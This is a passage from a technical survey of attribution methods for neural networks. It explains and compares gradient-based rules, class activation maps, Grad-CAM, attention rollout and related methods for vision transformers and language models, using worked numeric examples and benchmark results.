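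Arora and colleagues tested their method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of tasks and models. The tasks include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the others with activations from a different prompt, and measures how much of the difference between the right and wrong logits remains. On the secret test set, their method averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. In their own comparison on the public test set, it also beat AttnLRP, integrated gradients and every other method they ran.

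A score of 5.6 needs careful interpretation, because the model scores 1 with nothing replaced. Scores far above 1 mean that replacing components made the model favour the right answer more strongly. Arora and colleagues point this out and propose a second measure, based on whether the model still ranks the right answer above the wrong one. On that measure, their method sometimes came slightly behind integrated gradients.

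The rankings also help explain RelP's results. The weaker gradient methods' rankings differed from the learned ranking on MLPs but not on attention heads, while AttnLRP's ranking was among those that resembled it. So in both studies, the ordinary gradient is inaccurate mostly at the MLPs.

A backward rule is still better than a learned ranking for some purposes. A learned ranking takes thousands of training steps and describes a whole dataset of prompts, while AttnLRP can explain one answer to one prompt in a single backward pass. The learned ranking is also trained to optimise almost exactly what the benchmark measures, so a large lead there is less surprising than it would be on an unrelated test.

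### Softened gates

Some newer methods change the backward pass to get clearer pictures, an aim closer to that of guided backpropagation. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) treats a network as multiplying each input x by a matrix W(x) that depends on x. The "pullback" for a class is that class's row of W(x), used as a map without multiplying it by the input.

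Computing the pullback in a transformer means holding gates, attention weights and normalisation statistics constant, so most of the rules are familiar. One difference is that the method holds the mean constant as well as the divisor. For the vector (1, 3), multiplying by the input would then give scores of 0 and 3 for the second output, which add up to 3 although the output is 1.

In a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, the pullback is just the gradient. To get a different picture, Satkiewicz and colleagues soften the gates in the backward pass only:

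- At a ReLU, they multiply the signal by Φ(z/τ) instead of 1 or 0, with τ = 0.6.
- At a max-pooling layer, they divide the signal among all positions in the window, in proportion to exp(zᵢ/τ), with τ = 0.3.
- At SiLU and GELU, they could use σ(z/τ) and Φ(z/τ), but they set τ = 1, which gives the ordinary gate.

The ReLU formula uses Φ(z/τ) because this is the probability that the unit is on if small changes to the image give z a normal distribution around its current value, with standard deviation τ. The rule therefore imitates an average over nearby images in one backward pass, assuming the units vary independently.

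Here is the rule on the four units used earlier to compare deconvolution and guided backpropagation.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value z | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal from above | −1 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Softened gate | −1.00 | 0.19 | 2.00 | −0.00 |

The softened gate keeps the negative signal at unit 1, which guided backpropagation deletes. At unit 2, which was off but close to switching on, it passes a little of the signal of 4, while deconvolution passes all of it.

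The softened gate doesn't depend on the sign of the backward signal, so the explanation of why guided backpropagation copies its input doesn't apply here. With random weights, positive and negative signals would still cancel on average, and the map should look like noise, as the gradient does. Satkiewicz and colleagues didn't check this theoretical prediction, and none of the six metrics in their comparison involves random network weights.

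### What softening improves

Satkiewicz and colleagues compared gradients with pullbacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using three measures. Infidelity is the squared error when the map is used to predict how changes to the image will change the logit. Focus is the share of the map that falls on the right class in mosaics of several photographs. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map under small changes to the image.

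| Network and method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, gradient | 83.3 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50, softened pullback | 6.0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| PVT, gradient | 8.9 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| PVT, pullback | 6.3 | 0.62 | 1.07 |

The gain is large on the convolutional network and modest on PVT, a vision transformer that shrinks its token grid. PVT has no hard gates to soften, so its results test only the rules that hold quantities constant, and there is no evidence from transformers that softening helps. The effect of softening also depends on τ. On ResNet-50, lowering τ at the ReLUs from 0.6 to 0.3 raises infidelity from 6.0 to 25.5.

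To test class sensitivity, they correlated the map for the right class with the map for a random class. For the softened pullback on ResNet-50, the correlation averaged 0.06, but positive and negative correlations cancel in that average. The standard deviation was 0.42, against 0.23 for the plain gradient, so the two maps of a single photograph were often clearly related. A strong negative correlation means that both maps mark the same places with opposite signs. Guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for different classes. Softened pullbacks are probably much more class-sensitive than that, but less so than the average suggests, and less than the gradient.

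The most striking pictures come from a variant called PullbackAscent. It adds the pullback to the image, recomputes the pullback for the new image, and repeats this a few times. The map is the difference between the final and the original image. When the target is "ostrich", necks, beaks and feathers appear in photographs that contain no ostrich. Following the gradient for the same number of steps mostly produces noise.

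This is useful for seeing what the network associates with a class, but an ostrich's neck that isn't in a photograph can't explain the network's answer for that photograph. Maps from PullbackAscent for different classes are also more alike, with an average correlation of 0.21 on ResNet-50. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the method may reuse features that several classes share, which is plausible but could be said of any method that fails the test.

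### DAVE

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, also describe a vision transformer as a matrix that depends on the input. They write each layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where B is a bias, and apply the product rule:

derivative of F = L(X) + (derivative of L)(X) · X

The first term describes what the layer does to this input, and the second describes how that behaviour would change with the input. DAVE discards the second term at every layer. In practice this again holds the attention weights, divisors and gates constant, so DAVE, like the value-only rule, can't be used to explain why the model attended to a token.

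The map still contains a grid that follows the patch borders. To remove it, DAVE does the following:

1. Flip the image horizontally half of the time, rotate it by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to a tenth of its size, and add noise.
2. Compute the first term for the altered image.
3. Undo the flip, rotation and shift on the resulting map.
4. Average 50 such maps and multiply the average by the original image.

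Averaging weakens patterns tied to the patch grid, because they land in different places each time, and preserves those tied to the object, which end up in the same place.

Wróbel and colleagues tested class sensitivity with 500 mosaics, each made of four photographs of different classes. For each class, they measured the share of positive scores that fell on the photograph of that class. A method that ignored the class would average exactly 25%, because its shares on the four photographs add up to 100%.

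| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 32.7% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 37.5% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

DAVE's output clearly depends on the class. Averaging ordinary gradients over noisy copies of the input isn't enough, since SmoothGrad scores low, but AttnLRP achieves much of the gain by changing the backward rules, without any averaging. On ViT-B, DAVE uses 50 passes and improves on AttnLRP by less than two points. Wróbel and colleagues show the effect of each step of DAVE only in pictures, so it's unclear how much the flips and rotations contribute.

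DAVE's choice of what to discard is also more debatable than that of the single-layer rules. Wróbel and colleagues call the grid an artifact but acknowledge that such patterns contribute to the model's behaviour. If the network treats pixels near a patch border differently, a correct map should show that difference. Removing the grid makes the map clearer, and clarity was also one of Zeiler and Fergus's reasons for their ReLU rule.

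Wróbel and colleagues do not report testing DAVE on a network with random weights. This test matters more for DAVE than for most methods because its last step multiplies the map by the input image. As with gradient times input, that step alone could make a map look sensible even when the network is untrained.

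## Class activation maps and attention maps

The backward rules for transformers propagate a score back to the pixels. Another family of methods stops at an internal layer, computes a coarse grid of scores, and upsamples it to the size of the image. The grid comes from the last feature maps in a convolutional network and usually from the attention weights in a transformer.

### Class activation mapping

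Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used convolutional networks with only two steps after the last convolutional layer. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, and one linear layer turns the averages into logits. If Aₖ(p) is the value of feature map k at position p, and wₖ is the weight from that map to the chosen class, the logit is

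S = Σₖ wₖ Σₚ Aₖ(p) = Σₚ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)

This equation leaves out the bias, and the division by the number of positions, which only changes the scale. Both sides add the same products in a different order. On the right, each position has its own subtotal, M(p) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p), and these subtotals form the class activation map, or CAM.

Suppose the last layer has two 2 × 2 feature maps, the first with rows (4, 2) and (0, 0), and the second with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0). Their totals are 6 and 4, so weights of 0.5 and −0.25 give a logit of 3 − 1 = 2. The CAM has rows (2, 0.75) and (−0.75, 0), and its values also add up to 2.

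Each class's activation map combines the same feature maps with different weights. For one photograph of a building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

AlexNet and VGG-16 instead feed the last feature maps into fully connected layers with ReLUs, so no single weight connects a feature map to a class, and the logit doesn't split into one subtotal per position. The split only requires the logit to be linear in the feature maps, so a single fully connected layer with a separate weight for every position would also work. Global max pooling would not. In the example, it would pass on the maxima, 4 and 3, for a logit of 1.25, while the values of the map would still add up to 2.

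Zhou and colleagues tried average pooling and max pooling on a version of GoogLeNet and drew boxes around the brightest regions of the maps. The two networks classified photographs about equally well, but the top-5 localisation error, which allows five guesses at the class and its box, was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling. Zhou and colleagues think average pooling rewards a network for responding to the whole object, whereas one distinctive part is enough to produce a high maximum. Boxes drawn from the plain gradient of the original GoogLeNet had an error of 50.6%.

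To get CAMs from networks with fully connected layers, "Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" replaced those layers with a convolutional layer and global average pooling, then fine-tuned the networks on 1.3 million photographs. Classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9%. The resulting maps explain the altered networks and may not hold for the originals.

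### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to alter the network. Grad-CAM estimates each feature map's weight from the gradient, averaged over the map's Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

Grad-CAM(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p))

In a network built for CAM, the gradient is the same at every position and proportional to wₖ. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same map as CAM up to scale, except that its ReLU sets negative values to zero.

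If fully connected layers followed the two feature maps from the example, the gradient could differ from one position to the next.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for the first map | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second feature map | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient for the second map | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
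| Grad-CAM | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradients are 0.2 and −0.1, so the top left gets 0.2 · 4 = 0.8 and the top right gets 0.2 · 2 − 0.1 · 1 = 0.3. The top right has a positive score even though raising the first feature map there would lower the logit, because averaging discards the gradient at each position. A later variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient and would give the top right −0.8.

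Grad-CAM allows any differentiable operations after the feature maps it uses, whereas CAM requires a pooling step and one linear layer after the last feature maps. Grad-CAM still needs a layer whose units form a grid that lines up with the image. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures. When the question was about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map highlighted the hydrant's red lower part for the answer "red" and its yellow cap for "yellow".

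The grid matches the image only approximately. Each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on a much larger area of the photograph than the square it fills in the enlarged map. Because connections are local, that area is centred on the square, so the map usually highlights the right place. Grad-CAM located objects less well when Selvaraju and colleagues used feature maps from earlier layers, whose units respond to simpler patterns. But the last layer's grid is only about 14 × 14, so the map can miss thin objects such as bicycles, and Grad-CAM ranked last on CLEVR-XAI, where the objects are often small.

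The next table compares three ways of drawing boxes with VGG-16. A box counts as correct only if the network also predicts the right class.

| Method | Classification error | Localisation error, one guess | Localisation error, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 30.4% | 61.1% | 51.5% |
| CAM, on the altered network | 33.4% | 57.2% | 45.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 30.4% | 56.5% | 46.4% |

When each network gets one guess at the class, Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM in localization comes from VGG-16's better classification. Among correctly classified photographs, the box was right for about 62% with Grad-CAM and 64% with CAM.

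Selvaraju and colleagues also replaced the gradient in Grad-CAM with the signals from guided backpropagation and deconvolution. In a simpler version of the one-guess test, the error was 59.7% with the true gradient, 59.1% with the guided rule and 84.0% with the deconvolution rule. Deconvolution ignores which units were on in the fully connected layers, so in VGG-16 it gives a class the same weights αₖ for every photograph. Most of these photographs contain a single object, so the test can't detect whether the guided rule makes the maps less sensitive to class. In an example with a cat and a dog, the guided rule made the map for "tiger cat" less specific to the cat.

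Grad-CAM has helped researchers find a fault, as did the projections that Zeiler and Fergus used to fix AlexNet. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, but it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested checking the gender balance of the training photographs. That check could have been done without the maps, and it showed that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

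### Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse to show which details of an object matter. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map for the same class.

For example, suppose four pixels have guided backpropagation scores of 3, 2, 4 and 1 for both "cat" and "dog", since guided maps barely change between classes. If Grad-CAM gives 1, 1, 0, 0 for "cat" and 0, 0, 1, 1 for "dog", the products are 3, 2, 0, 0 for "cat" and 0, 0, 4, 1 for "dog". The guided scores add fine detail, but the products differ between classes only because of the Grad-CAM scores.

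Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the Guided Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, which matter for recognising that kind of cat. The stripes probably do matter, but the map is poor evidence for it, because Grad-CAM selects the region containing the cat, and guided backpropagation would show the stripes there for nearly any class. This also fits Guided Grad-CAM's weak results in the randomisation tests.

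Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps made from photographs that contained two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. Workers were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation, where guessing would give about 50%. Multiplying deconvolution by Grad-CAM raised its score from 53.3% to 61.2%. The improvement is modest, since workers still misread more than a third of the combined maps.

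A comparison with occlusion suggests that the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM adds little information about the network. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation alone.

### Putting tokens back on a grid

Grad-CAM needs feature maps, and a vision transformer's patch tokens can be arranged to form them. In ViT-B/16, the 196 patch tokens go on a 14 × 14 grid that matches the positions of their patches in the image. Each entry of the token vectors, taken across the grid, then serves as one feature map, and the Grad-CAM formulas stay the same.

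Grad-CAM returns a blank map when applied to the final patch tokens of ViT-B/16. The classifier reads only the class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch, after the last block, so the gradient at the final patch tokens is zero, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. They instead used the class token's attention weights in the last attention layer as the feature map. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) kept the patch tokens but took them from an earlier layer, and found by trial that layer 8 worked best. Results reported as "Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16" can therefore come from different methods.

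Global mixing weakens the link between a token and its position in the image. By layer 8, a token's vector can contain information from any patch. A high score at a position shows that the vector there matters for the class, but the information in it might have come from the opposite corner of the image. Skip connections preserve some of each token's original content, so the link doesn't disappear, but it is no longer guaranteed as it is with local connections.

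### Raw attention and attention rollout

Attention weights can be used directly as a map. The class token's row in the last attention layer, averaged over the attention heads, has one weight for every patch. This map, called raw attention, has the same weakness as the token grid. The weights measure how much each token contributed to the class token in that layer, but those tokens already contained information mixed from different patches.

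Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace the mixtures back to the input with a method called attention rollout. Let Wₗ be the matrix of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the heads, with one row per receiving token. The skip connection adds each token's old vector to the result, so they mix in the identity matrix I:

Tₗ = 0.5 · Wₗ + 0.5 · I

Rollout = T_L · … · T₂ · T₁

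L is the number of layers, and later layers are on the left. Some papers, such as *GMAR* (2025), omit the factors of ½ and use W + I. This doubles every entry in each layer's matrix but leaves the map the same after rescaling.

This example has two layers and three tokens (the class token and patches 1 and 2). The table shows the first layer's attention weights and the resulting rows of T₁.

| Receiving token | Attention weights (class token, patch 1, patch 2) | Row of T₁ |
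|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Patch 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Patch 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

In the second layer, only the class token's row matters for the map. If its attention weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, its row of T₂ is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1. Multiplying this row by T₁ gives

0.6 · (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) + 0.3 · (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) + 0.1 · (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.46, 0.31, 0.23)

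Raw attention in the last layer is three times as high for patch 1 as for patch 2. Rollout reduces this ratio to about 1.3 to one, because earlier layers had already mixed much of patch 2 into the vector at patch 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested raw attention and rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word with a placeholder, ranked the words by how much this changed the correct answer's probability, and compared that ranking with each map's. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. But raw attention in the first layer scored 0.69, probably because the tokens had not yet mixed there. On a larger pretrained model that classifies film reviews, they compared the maps with input gradients, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and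 0.13 for rollout.

Rollout assumes that only attention moves information and that the attention weights measure how much. If token j has a value vector close to zero, an attention weight of 0.9 on it transfers almost nothing, but rollout still counts the full weight. Rollout also ignores the small fully connected networks and doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats its results as a description of propagation through attention, separate from the exact changes in the token vectors.

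*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout captures a transformer's routing of information more closely than gradient-based methods can. This is plausible for routing, but the rollout formula doesn't depend on the class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has the same map for both. The paper doesn't apply rollout to Swin, which merges tokens and so has attention matrices of different sizes that can't simply be multiplied together.

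Language models that generate text pose a further difficulty for rollout, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour the first tokens of the input. When *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on such a model with images in the prompt, the maps instead had large artefacts at the last two image patches. On the same test, rollout marked 1.3% of what it should have, compared with 13.7% for the paper's own method, which changes attention weights and measures the effect.

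### Bringing the class into attention maps

Chefer and colleagues multiply matrices across layers, as rollout does, but compute each matrix differently. For each attention weight, they multiply the gradient of the class logit with respect to the weight by the relevance that a version of LRP assigns to it. They then set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix. Suppose the weight from the class token to some patch has a gradient of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.2 in one head, and −0.4 and 0.3 in another. The products are 0.10 and −0.12, so averaging over the two heads gives the patch (0.10 + 0) / 2 = 0.05.

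The maps were tested on ViT-B/16. The removal score in the table is the network's average accuracy as the highest-scoring pixels are removed, so lower is better. Overlap measures how closely each map matches the true outline of the object in 4,276 photographs.

| Map | Removal score | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 40.8% |
| Raw attention | 24.0 | 46.4% |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 55.4% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 62.0% |

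Both attention maps scored better than Grad-CAM, although only Grad-CAM depends on the class. Most of these photographs contain one main object, so a map can score well by finding it. Chefer and colleagues also repeated the removal test with maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one, which should help a class-sensitive method. Their method's score improved from 17.0 to 16.0. The gain is small, but the correct and predicted classes differ only where the network is wrong. In selected photographs of two objects, their method marked a different object for each class.

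Rollout's multiplication across layers mattered less than the new components. With the last block alone, the method still had a removal score of 18.0 and an overlap of 59.9%, both better than rollout over all the blocks.

*Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024) combines attention with gradients in a way closer to Grad-CAM. Its feature map is the class token's row of attention scores in each head. It multiplies this map, patch by patch, by the positive part of the logit's gradient and sums the results over all heads and layers. The gradient travels back to earlier blocks along the skip connections around attention, so it leaves out the effect of one attention layer on the next.

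Leem and Seo also apply a sigmoid to the attention scores in place of the network's softmax, which exaggerates peaks. For scores of 1, 2 and 5, softmax gives 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94, while the sigmoid gives 0.73, 0.88 and 0.99. They found that softmax peaks often fell on plain background and dominated the maps of rollout and of Chefer and colleagues' method.

The sigmoid removes the peaks but makes the map less faithful, because the third token did supply 94% of the weight in the forward pass. Subtracting 3 from all three scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged but lowers the sigmoid values to 0.12, 0.27 and 0.88. The map can therefore change when the computation it describes doesn't, as AttnLRP's relevance scores can.

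On ImageNet photographs, Attention Guided CAM's overlap with boxes around the objects was 52%, against 36% for rollout and 20% for Chefer and colleagues' method. In the removal test, where the score is the gap between removing the least and the most relevant pixels first, the scores were much closer, at 0.37, 0.27 and 0.34 respectively. The large difference in overlap is partly due to how Leem and Seo turn maps into boxes. They keep only pixels above half of the map's range, which leaves very little of a map with one sharp peak. Under this rule, Chefer and colleagues' maps covered only 22% of the boxed area, but 91% of what they marked was inside the box.

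LeGrad, the method of Bousselham and colleagues, drops the attention weights from the map and keeps only their gradients. In each layer it averages the token vectors, applies the final classifier to the average to get a class score s, and computes the gradient of s with respect to every attention weight. It sets negative gradients to zero, averages over heads and receiving tokens, and then averages the maps of all layers. An attention layer's output for token i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, so the gradient is

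∂s/∂aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ

where gᵢ is the gradient at that output. This is how much the score would rise if token i attended more to token j. With a gradient of 2 and an attention weight of 0.01, the actual contribution is 0.02, but LeGrad scores the patch by the 2. It can therefore mark a patch that the network could have used but hardly did. LeGrad also assumes that a classifier trained on the last layer's output makes sense for earlier layers.

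The next table compares methods on a ViT-B/16 trained to match images with text. CheferCAM, a later and simpler method from Chefer and colleagues' group, weights attention by its gradient. TextSpan compares internal features with a text description and uses no gradients. Ranking quality measures overlap without a cut-off.

| Map | Overlap with a cut-off | Ranking quality | Removal score (lower is better) |
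|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 40.6% | 74.5% | 23.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.5% | 70.3% | 22.9 |
| CheferCAM | 47.5% | 78.3% | 17.7 |
| TextSpan | 40.3% | 81.4% | 14.3 |
| LeGrad | 58.7% | 82.5% | 14.0 |

LeGrad is far ahead of TextSpan on the first measure but nearly tied with it on the other two. The first measure again uses a cut-off at half of the map's range, so maps that spread evenly over an object score higher. The same caveat applies to OpenImages, a dataset with thousands of labels, where LeGrad had its most striking result, scoring 48.4% against 9.4% for TextSpan with that cut-off. LeGrad has a clearer advantage in speed, producing 96 maps per second, compared with 21 for CheferCAM and about 4 for TextSpan.

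### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were reading attention weights as explanations before vision transformers existed. Many recurrent networks of the 2010s had one attention layer on top of an LSTM, and papers displayed its weights as a heatmap over the words. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for this practice: attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They found that neither held reliably.

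For the first test, they used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for the LSTM and about 0.65 for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. The gap was wider on newsgroup posts, where the averages were about 0.1 and 0.65. The likely reason is that an LSTM's state at one word also contains information about its neighbours, so a weight on that state isn't a weight on that word alone.

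In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found others that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. Different weights can give the same output because the network adds up the weighted contributions. If three words' states would push the output by 2, 0 and 1, then weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give 1.2, and so do weights of 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The first set favours the first word, while the second favours the third.

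Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the second argument. A network's attention weights can't vary freely because its trained parameters compute them, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. When a model reduces a 179-word review to a single number, many sets of weights can produce the same output.

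They first checked whether attention mattered by training LSTMs with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by less than 0.01. Changing the attention weights proves little on those datasets, because the network performs almost as well without learned weights. On hospital records of diabetes, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

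Next they used attention weights from one network to guide a simpler one that processes each word separately. They also trained LSTMs to keep their predictions while moving their attention away from the original weights, and used these "adversarial" weights to guide the simpler network too. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
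|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three of the four tasks, so they aren't arbitrary. On the anaemia task, however, the adversarial weights did just as well, so Jain and Wallace's objection still holds there. The test is also limited because an LSTM reads the whole text before it sets its weights, so the weights can carry useful information about the answer without showing how the LSTM reached it.

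Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods whose median rank correlation was below 0.5, so weak agreement isn't unique to attention. But in Jain and Wallace's experiments, gradients and the effect of deleting a word correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

Later work asked why anyone would prefer attention as an explanation, rather than whether it can be one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to rank input words by their importance to a prediction should use methods designed for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention agrees with measures of importance, and studied whether attention maps increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. They concluded that attention can't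 serve as an explanation even in those tasks. Trust is a different criterion from accuracy, though, because an accurate map of a bad model should lower trust.

The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) said the debate was unlikely to end soon, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still describes it as open. Part of the disagreement arises because studies ask the same question about different networks. The 2019 experiments concern a single attention layer above an LSTM, while a transformer has attention in every block. In Mehri and colleagues' removal test on vision transformers, raw attention beat gradient times input, so it contains information about which patches the network uses. In Chefer and colleagues' tests, adding gradients and relevance to raw attention improved the results further. Attention weights can thus provide evidence of which patches a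 transformer used, but explaining why it preferred one class to another requires a method that takes the class into account.
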